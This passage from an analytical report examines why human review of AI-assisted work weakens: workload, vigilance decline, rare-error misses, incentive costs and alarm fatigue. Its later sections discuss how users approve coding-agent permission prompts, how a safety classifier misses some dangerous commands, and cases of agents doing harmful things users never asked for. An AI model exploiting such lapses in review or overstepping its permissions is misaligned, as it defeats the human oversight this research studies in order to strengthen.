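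Deaths in the hospital were also linked to sustained load. A week with occupancy ten points above normal was associated with an increase of about 2.2 percentage points in the death rate, which averaged 6.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4 points. Occupancy during the patient's own stay had no significant effect on deaths in the hospital, but it led to earlier discharges, which were associated with a very small increase in deaths after patients went home.

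This evidence is observational and comes from one hospital, and busy weeks may differ from quiet ones in ways the records don't show. Checking letters is more like discharging patients than transporting them, because the supervisor decides when to stop. An office that clears its queue quickly on a busy afternoon may therefore have done less checking.

*Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies from hospitals, banks, shops and call centers and concluded that the effect of load depends on the setting. Under pressure, people may skip optional steps or work faster because others can see them. They may also slow down because they are handling too many cases at once. For example, emergency doctors became less productive once they had more than six patients at a time.

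Some of the evidence that people cut corners is also weaker than it looks. Delasay and colleagues report that Long and Mathews found patients left a crowded intensive care unit sooner because they waited less for a transfer, while the amount of care stayed the same. Mæstad and co-authors found that doctors with more patients did not ask fewer relevant questions or do fewer examinations. Berry Jaeker and Tucker found that hospital stays became shorter as wards filled up but lengthened again above 93% occupancy, perhaps because there was nobody left to send home early. A supervisor who has already skipped the safest-looking items might likewise run out of easy ways to save time.

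A short burst of extra work can also have lasting effects. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, built a model of a lending center at a large British bank and calibrated it with interviews, observations and company records. In the model, temporary increases in demand permanently lowered the standard of service, partly because the bank's goals for quality slipped. If an office gets through a busy month by cutting the check on each letter to 3 minutes, managers may start to treat 3 minutes as normal and plan the next year's staffing around it.

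*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes months of overload at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer, and the company came close in April 2026. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

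Neither the share of changes that engineers later reversed nor the number of fixes after approval rose. Reviewers may have skipped mainly safe changes, as the rational reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's model would, or automated review may have caught the mistakes. Some errors may also not have surfaced yet. Because He and colleagues did not measure the catch rate, their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

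### Load that grows every year

Hiring another supervisor solves the problem only until the workload grows to fill the added capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an argument for why this may keep happening. If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring and training add a fixed amount of review capacity each year, the load grows faster every year and eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start.

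If the load grows at an annual rate *g*, an institution that doubles its capacity once delays reaching full capacity by ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years, or 2.6 years at 30% growth. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. Halving the rate to 15% would make any remaining spare capacity last almost twice as long.

Delays become a problem well before load exceeds capacity. At 30% growth, the hypothetical supervisor with 48 items a day would reach full utilization in about ten months, but after eight months the average wait would already be close to two hours.

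The simulations in *Flow-by-Flow* assume that the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time needed for each by 10% to 40%, with no direct evidence for the second range. The argument is about institutions that anyone can submit work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It explicitly excludes medical diagnosis by a fixed staff, where the institution controls the caseload. An office with a fixed number of workers is closer to that case, because the employer can limit how much they submit.

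AI can still raise the output of a fixed team quickly. Output doubled in ten months at the company that He and colleagues studied, though this does not show that it will keep doubling. Employers may have less control over the volume of work when AI agents generate it for one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists one possible failure of such systems as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

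If checking tools improved as quickly as drafting tools, review capacity might also grow by a percentage each year, and the load would not necessarily overtake it. *Flow-by-Flow* instead treats better tools as a limited boost to capacity, on the grounds that whoever is responsible for the work must also verify what an AI checker has approved.

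## Missing rare errors over long periods of checking

A supervisor with enough time to check every item can still miss errors, because people find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom turns up. Psychologists have described three separate effects. Detection tends to fall the longer a person keeps watch (the vigilance decrement). In some tasks it falls further when items arrive faster (the event-rate effect). People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

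In a supervised team, these effects have different causes. Longer review sessions cause the vigilance decrement. Adding workers makes items arrive faster but doesn't change the share that are flawed, which in the hypothetical office is one in 20 whether the team has five workers or ten. A better AI tool makes errors rarer, even if the team stays the same size.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

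Signal detection theory distinguishes between two reasons a supervisor may catch a smaller share of errors. The supervisor may have become worse at telling flawed work from sound work, or may now want more evidence before objecting.

Suppose a supervisor feels some level of suspicion about every letter, averaging 0 for sound letters and 2 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The supervisor sends back any letter whose level of suspicion is above a cut-off, called the response criterion. Sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here.

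| Supervisor | *d*′ | Cut-off | Flawed letters caught | Sound letters sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Higher cut-off | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

The last two supervisors have the same catch rate for different reasons, and only their false alarms show the difference. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that many vigilance experiments produce too few false alarms to separate sensitivity from the criterion. In an office, a supervisor whose criterion is too high may need to hear about the consequences of missed errors, while one whose sensitivity has dropped may need a rest or better evidence.

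### Time on watch

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that performance declined clearly after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening for signals. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

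*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15 minutes, and that it occurs earlier in harder tasks.

For decades researchers disagreed about whether sensitivity falls or the cut-off rises. See and colleagues (1995) combined 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions. The average effect was 0.71, measured as the change in sensitivity divided by the random variation in scores.

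The event rate mattered differently depending on the task. When people had to compare a physical signal, such as a flash of light, to a standard they remembered, the average effect was 0.38 at low event rates and 0.72 at high ones. When everything they needed to compare was in view, the effect was slightly smaller at high rates (0.74) than at low ones (0.91). A supervisor checking a letter against a rule makes the first kind of comparison if they work from memory and the second if they have the rule open alongside. But only 39 of the conditions that See and colleagues classified used letters, digits or other symbols, and just four of those had a low event rate, so the analysis is weak evidence about reading.

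Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may also be a statistical artifact. Someone who makes almost no false alarms at the start can't make many fewer later. If that person starts to require stronger evidence before flagging an error, they catch fewer errors while their false alarms barely change, so their calculated sensitivity falls.

Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and co-authors that tested this by asking participants to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. Most other words named ordinary objects, but one group's list also included some animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. The researchers compared responses to the two kinds of animal and found that the cut-off for responding had risen over time but sensitivity had not fallen. A reanalysis of a large dataset from another task pointed to lapses, moments when people stopped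 responding to the display at all.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that a loss of sensitivity may still occur in some cases. A supervisor catches a smaller share of errors whether sensitivity declines or attention lapses, but a lapse means that some items get no real check, however careful the supervisor is with the rest.

### Depleted attention or too little stimulation

One explanation for the decline is that each judgment uses some of a limited supply of attention, which runs down faster than it recovers. This fits the event-rate effect well, and it also fits the earlier decline in harder tasks. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, a paper on analysts who watch for cyberattacks, compares the supply to a car's fuel, which runs out sooner at high speed. However, the fuel is an analogy, and the event-rate effect may also arise because a faster stream leaves less time to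 look at each item.

The other main explanation is that monotonous work provides too little stimulation, so alertness drops and the mind wanders. Mackworth's telephone call is good evidence for this, because a call gives people something new to do but little rest. In another experiment Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Caffeine and other stimulants can also counter the decline, even in rats. But a short break might restore attention as well as relieve boredom, so these results don't rule out depletion.

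Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the findings. On the same day, a supervisor could plausibly lose focus both from the strain of an hour of difficult case files and from the monotony of an hour of near-identical letters.

A third explanation is that people's expectations change. An analysis of 30 studies found that observers at first reported more signals than there were, then reported fewer as they learned how rare signals were. The decline over a session may therefore be partly a prevalence effect that takes time to appear.

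### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that rarity causes misses even when the target stays in view. Untrained participants searched for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage, with no time limit. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* recounts that participants completed about 2,000 trials with a target in 2% of the images and a few hundred with a target in half of them. They missed targets significantly more often when targets were rare, and raised fewer false alarms.

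Other researchers have since repeated the result many times. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people greatly raised their cut-off for reporting a target (an average effect of 1.80 standard deviations) but showed no consistent change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

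A higher cut-off makes sense for someone who wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If a share *p* of items is flawed, the cut-off that minimizes the total number of mistakes is

*d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′.

For a supervisor with a *d*′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Share of items flawed | Best cut-off | Flawed items caught | Sound items sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
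| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

If 50 of 1,000 letters are flawed, a supervisor with a cut-off of 1 misses 8 of them and sends back about 151 sound ones. With a cut-off of 2.5, the supervisor misses 34 and sends back only 6, so total mistakes fall from 159 to 40. Workers and managers would probably be happier with the supervisor who uses the higher cut-off, as long as they didn't know about the 34 missed letters.

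In the calculation, a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cut-off at a 5% error rate goes back to 1. A supervisor therefore needs to know both how rare errors are and how much harm a missed one does.

People who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people took about 2.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent in the ordinary condition, where targets were rare. They took 3.0 seconds when the researchers added trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a target. A supervisor of a very accurate team may therefore be at a point on the catch-rate curve with less review time than the schedule allows.

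### Radiologists and airport screeners

Experience does not remove the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that workload showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer.

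The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the laboratory. The 15 cancers that the practice had missed were visible to at least some readers, since at least one of the six found each of them and all six found the same seven.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but knowing they were being tested could also have made them search harder.

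A rise in the cut-off may not explain the whole difference either. False alarms were 20% in normal work and 27% in the laboratory. In the simple model above, a rise in the cut-off that reduced false alarms by that much would lower the catch rate from 88% to about 83%, not to 70%. The rest of the drop would have to come from lower sensitivity, but with only 50 healthy cases, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to settle the question.

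Newly trained airport screeners and specialists who read cervical cancer tests show similar effects. People can also miss a rare kind of target even if they often find other kinds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, a supervisor who corrects spelling mistakes all day might easily miss the one letter that cites a repealed law.

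Most attempts to restore detection have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Some evidence suggests that such bursts also help airport screeners. Becker and colleagues note that showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. Planting known errors in the work a supervisor checks would apply the same idea as the bursts.

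Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for supervisors, who seldom learn whether each decision was right. Caruso and colleagues found that the cut-off rose much more when people got feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and widen the category as clear cases become scarce. A supervisor whose team has improved might start sending back letters for trivial faults. The number of corrections would then stay steady, hiding both the improvement and any serious errors that still got through. However, Caruso and colleagues note that this widening does not reliably occur in visual search.

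### Monitoring reliable systems alongside other work

Rare failures are especially easy to miss when a person is busy with something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who monitored an automated system for failures while performing other tasks in a flight simulation. They became complacent when the system was consistently reliable. But when monitoring was the only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

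In later simulations, people flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. They were much worse at monitoring when the automation was as reliable as real systems, and they got worse with experience.

A supervisor of many AI-assisted workers is in a similar position. Most of the work they review is sound, and they also have questions to answer, deadlines to meet and work of their own. Adding workers brings more work to review and more of these competing tasks. Setting aside uninterrupted time for review may therefore help even if the total review time stays the same, although the flight experiments did not test this.

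The comparison is limited because a pilot has to steer and watch the instruments at the same time, whereas a supervisor can finish reading a letter before answering a message. When time is short, it is also sensible for a supervisor to read less of the work of reliable workers and more of the work of those who often make mistakes, as long as they still check the reliable workers often enough to notice a change.

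### Clock faces and case files

An error in a letter, a block of code or a case file stays on the page, unlike a brief signal on a dial, so a supervisor who loses concentration for ten seconds can read the paragraph again. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals stay visible. However, the food inspectors in the study by Ibanez and Toffel cited fewer violations as the day went on, even though problems such as a dirty kitchen do not disappear during an inspection. So fatigue can still matter for lasting errors in real work, but the half-hour decline in the clock experiments is a poor guide to how large the effect is or when it appears.

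The event-rate findings apply least well to the hypothetical supervisor. In one laboratory experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, sounds arrived every two or four seconds on average, while the supervisor would get one item every 45 seconds even with 40 workers. Larger teams reduce the catch rate mainly by leaving less time for each item, as the catch-rate curve assumes. Someone who clicks through approval prompts every few seconds works at a pace much closer to the experiment's.

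The prevalence effect transfers better, because it appears with images that stay on screen, with experts and in real clinical work. But a radiologist looking for cancer knows roughly what it looks like. An error in a document may be a false statement, a missing fact or a bad argument, and finding it can take reasoning as well as looking. The image experiments don't show how much rarity matters in that kind of search.

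### The cost of paying people to look for rare errors

Companies also have to give people a reason to keep checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes a model by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which providing that incentive becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI system gets a share *p* of items wrong. A reviewer can pass the AI's output on unread or spend effort worth *c* checking it, which catches a share *q* of the errors. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus *R* for each item that turns out to be correct.

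An unread item is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and a checked item with probability 1 − *p* + *pq*. Checking therefore raises the reviewer's expected bonus by *Rpq*, and is worth the effort only if

*R* ≥ *c*/(*pq*).

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $3 in time and effort and catches 75% of errors. The table compares an employer who can see each check, and so can pay $3 for it, with one who pays only for correct results.

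| AI error rate | Cost per error found, checking visible | Bonus needed per correct item | Cost per error found, paying for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80 | $80 | About $2,100 |
| 1% | $400 | $400 | About $53,000 |

When errors become five times rarer, an employer who pays for each check spends five times as much per error found, because the reviewer has to read five times as many items. An employer who pays for results spends 25 times as much per error found, because the bonus has to be five times larger and the employer pays it on five times as many items.

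Random spot checks do not solve the problem if the reviewer still earns the bonus for correct output, since most unread items are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on accuracy and rises with better results, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate *p* approaches zero. Their general result guarantees only growth at least in line with the logarithm of 1/*p*. At that minimum rate, the payment would slightly more than double as the error rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, whereas a simple bonus would have to be 50 times larger. Planting known errors avoids the problem because the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

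These costs depend on the assumption that payments can't be negative. At a 1% error rate, an employer who could fine the reviewer $400 for each escaped error would create the same incentive to check. A fixed payment of $4 an item would then cover the $3 of effort and an average fine of $1. Few people would accept a job in which one mistake could cost more than a day's pay, but the risk of losing a job or a professional license works somewhat like a fine. Many supervisors also check work because they care about the people it affects, which the model doesn't include. The paradox is therefore more convincing for low-paid, anonymous reviewers than for a senior nurse or engineer whose name is on the result.

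In Bastani and Cachon's model, a company may rationally delay using better AI, accept occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton suggests that a more attractive option is AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. A supervisor could then concentrate on the weak areas, where errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile.

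### When rarer errors outweigh weaker checking

A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. If the error rate falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁ while the catch rate falls from *d*₀ to *d*₁, a smaller share of items leaves with a flaw as long as

*p*₁(1 − *d*₁) < *p*₀(1 − *d*₀).

In the hypothetical office, 5% of items contain errors and a supervisor of five workers catches about 75% of them, so about 1.25% of items go out flawed. The table shows how far the catch rate could fall with a more accurate AI tool before the share of flawed items going out was back to 1.25%.

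| New error rate | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 69% |
| 2.5% | 50% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 1.25% | 0% |

If the error rate fell to 1.25%, the office would do as well as before even if the supervisor caught nothing. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers when prevalence was 50% and 30% when it was 1%. If a better AI tool raised a supervisor's miss rate by the same factor of 2.5, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to 2% to compensate. A modest improvement in the tool would probably weaken checking less than that, because it would change prevalence much less. Better AI should therefore usually reduce the share of all items that go out with errors, even if the supervisor misses a larger share of the errors that remain.

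The advantage can disappear if the company uses the improvement to justify a larger team. Suppose the error rate halves to 2.5% and the supervisor takes on ten workers instead of five. Each item now gets 3 minutes, and the shorter reviews alone reduce the catch rate to 53%. The share of items that go out flawed stays at about 1.2%, but the team sends out twice as many items, so escaped errors rise from 0.7 a day to 1.4. To keep escaped errors at 0.7 a day, the error rate would have to fall to about 1.3%, and further still if the supervisor became less watchful because errors were rare.

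The break-even also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an AI tool removes spelling mistakes but leaves wrong benefit decisions, the error rate could fall by half without any claimant being better off.

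## Alarm fatigue and repeated approval requests

A supervisor of 20 workers who has 90 seconds for each item may stop trying to read everything and open only the items that software flags as possibly wrong. Similarly, an AI agent may stop before a risky step and ask a person for permission. Both arrangements depend on people taking each warning or request seriously. Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to warnings after exposure to many, most of them unimportant.

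### How often a flag is right

Suppose the software in the hypothetical office flags 90% of flawed items and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. If a share *p* of items is flawed, the share of flags that are right is

0.9*p*/(0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

Twenty workers submit 240 items a day, which gives these results:

| Share of items flawed | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right |
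|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.8 | 22.8 | 33.6 | 32% |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 23.4 | 28.8 | 19% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 23.8 | 25.9 | 8% |

A better AI drafting tool can make each warning less credible. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the supervisor has only about eight fewer flags to check, because about two-thirds of the flags were on sound items and the software still flags those. To keep 32% of flags correct at the lower error rate, the software would have to flag about 2% of sound items instead of 10%. Adding workers, by contrast, increases the number of flags proportionally but doesn't change the share that are correct.

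Flags can be very useful even when most of them are wrong. At a 5% error rate, a supervisor who spends 6 minutes on each flag needs 202 minutes a day and finds 75% of the errors in flagged items, according to the catch-rate curve, or 68% of all errors. Skimming all 240 items takes the full 360 minutes and catches 33% of all errors. But reviewing flags loses its advantage over skimming if the supervisor dismisses more than about half of the flags unread.

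People may well dismiss that many flags. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, describe a habit called probability matching, in which people respond to a warning about as often as it turns out to be right. If the tool had a 5% error rate, a supervisor who did this would check 32% of flags and catch 22% of all errors. At a 1% error rate, the supervisor would check 8% of flags and catch 6% of errors. The number of missed errors would still fall from 9.4 to 2.3 a day, but almost entirely because the tool made fewer errors.

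Ignoring some flags may also be a reasonable use of the supervisor's time. If each flag takes 6 minutes to check, the supervisor spends 25 minutes for each error found when 5% of items are flawed, and 96 minutes when 1% are.

### Nurses' response to alarms

Hospital monitors are an extreme case. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that as many as 85% to 99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

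*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) tested whether nurses respond more slowly after exposure to nonactionable alarms. The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Staff judged from the recordings whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

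The researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared those times to the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Estimated response, intensive care | Estimated response, general ward |
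|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the pattern in the ward recordings is less even. The median response in the recordings was slightly faster in the highest group (8.3 minutes) than in the lowest (9.8), but the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57 minutes in the highest group and more than 17 in the lowest. The highest group included only 58 alarms, so a few patients could account for much of this difference.

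The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the patient was. A nurse may also have had good reason to wait. If a monitor has sounded 80 times and the nurse has just seen that the child keeps kicking a sensor loose, the next alarm probably doesn't mean an emergency.

A larger study by Bonafide's team supports that caution. It covered 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that, after adjustment for other factors, non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to such alarms may matter more than exposure in the past two hours. Consistent with this, nurses with less than a year of experience took 4.4 minutes to respond, while the others took 8.8, although experienced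 nurses may also have been better at recognizing alarms that could wait.

Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes. This is unusually direct evidence that people respond more slowly to warnings when they cover more cases, although hospitals tend to assign a nurse to one patient when that patient is very ill, which may explain some of the difference. Livernois's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that responses also became 15% slower with each hour of the shift. If those increases compound, a response in the eighth hour would take more than two and a half times as long as in the first.

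Yet *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses reached the bedside in under a minute, on average, when the alarm was actionable. They seem to have been good at predicting which alarms were important. They knew the patients, and the monitors also distinguished lethal heart rhythms, which got a response in 1.2 minutes, from less serious problems. A supervisor would have less to go on if the flags all looked the same and the letters were about strangers.

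### Reminders and drug alerts for doctors

Alarm fatigue could arise in at least two ways. People may get too many warnings at once to pick out the useful ones, which Ancker and colleagues call cognitive overload. They may also gradually stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, which is desensitization. Countering overload requires fewer warnings, but changing how a warning looks might be enough to counter desensitization.

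Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

The results for reminders are more consistent with overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

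If the first of these associations is causal, adding reminders can reduce the number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With five reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to about 10%, or only 0.5 per visit. But clinicians with more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems, for whom a routine reminder was less urgent. The study adjusted for the number of illnesses, which only partly measures how complicated a patient's problems are.

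Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders. This is only weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because a full-time doctor sees more patients in a year than a part-time one without having to hurry more, and the records did not include time pressure or interruptions.

The test for desensitization covered only six new reminders, because the others lacked enough data to follow over time. Clinicians' acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of the six, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

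Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analyzed 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors at a hospital in Seoul, where a new system showed alerts beside the prescription without interrupting the doctor. The share of alerts that doctors overrode began to rise after about a year. It was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first 12, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts. This could be fatigue, but doctors may also have learned which alerts were unhelpful.

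### What a high override rate can show

Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In their own data, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. These figures don't measure how many alerts doctors wrongly ignored.

In the hypothetical office, when 1% of items are flawed, the supervisor gets about 26 flags a day, two of which are correct. A perfect supervisor would catch both errors and dismiss the other 24 flags, an override rate of 92%. A supervisor who dismissed every flag unread would catch neither error, but the override rate would be only eight points higher, at 100%. To tell these supervisors apart, managers would have to know what happened to the two correct flags.

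Override rates can fall without anyone paying closer attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts. If the hospital removed 500 of those 930 and pharmacists responded to the rest as before, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. Removing the alerts would still save time.

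Doctors often override an alert because they have information that the software lacks, for example that the patient has taken the two flagged drugs together for years. Neither Ancker and colleagues nor Cha and colleagues could check whether the overrides in their data were appropriate.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Users have to answer a permission prompt before anyone knows whether anything is wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can wait for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. The user is usually a worker rather than a supervisor, but the supervisor may treat the worker's approval as a first check.

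Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Like a high override rate, a high approval rate is not enough to establish alarm fatigue. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

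To test a case in which approval was clearly wrong, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when the tester approved. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides which actions to block.

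| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. A person who checks what a classifier has already passed may therefore add little, at least with prompts like these.

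Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits alarm fatigue, since the danger was equally clear throughout. However, Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start.

Fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. They may have been in the habit of approving commands at work, or may not have understood these ones. Some may not have cared because nothing of theirs was at risk, so the 13.6% figure could be too low for developers protecting their own data, although people who know they are being tested usually try harder.

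Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. That result is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

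When dangerous actions are rare, most of the classifier's blocks can be false alarms. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would lead to about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. The user sees few of these mistakes because, after a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and manual approval resumes only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

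The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why people approve without looking

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

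People who review finished work carefully do not seem to be more careful with approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-generated code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not significant. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who reported none (43%). A supervisor therefore can't assume that a worker who corrects drafts thoroughly also checks an agent's actions thoroughly.

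Approval prompts may also give people too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, which gives less information than a summary of changes or a plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. Users had allowed actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt did not make the command's effect clear in 31.

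Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared to 3% of permission prompts. Plans are rarer and written in ordinary language, which may make them easier to question. But users may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

### Whether fewer requests get more attention

If people approve carelessly because they get too many requests, sending them fewer should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions.

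One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight safe actions and left the other ten for participants to decide. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or be asked each time.

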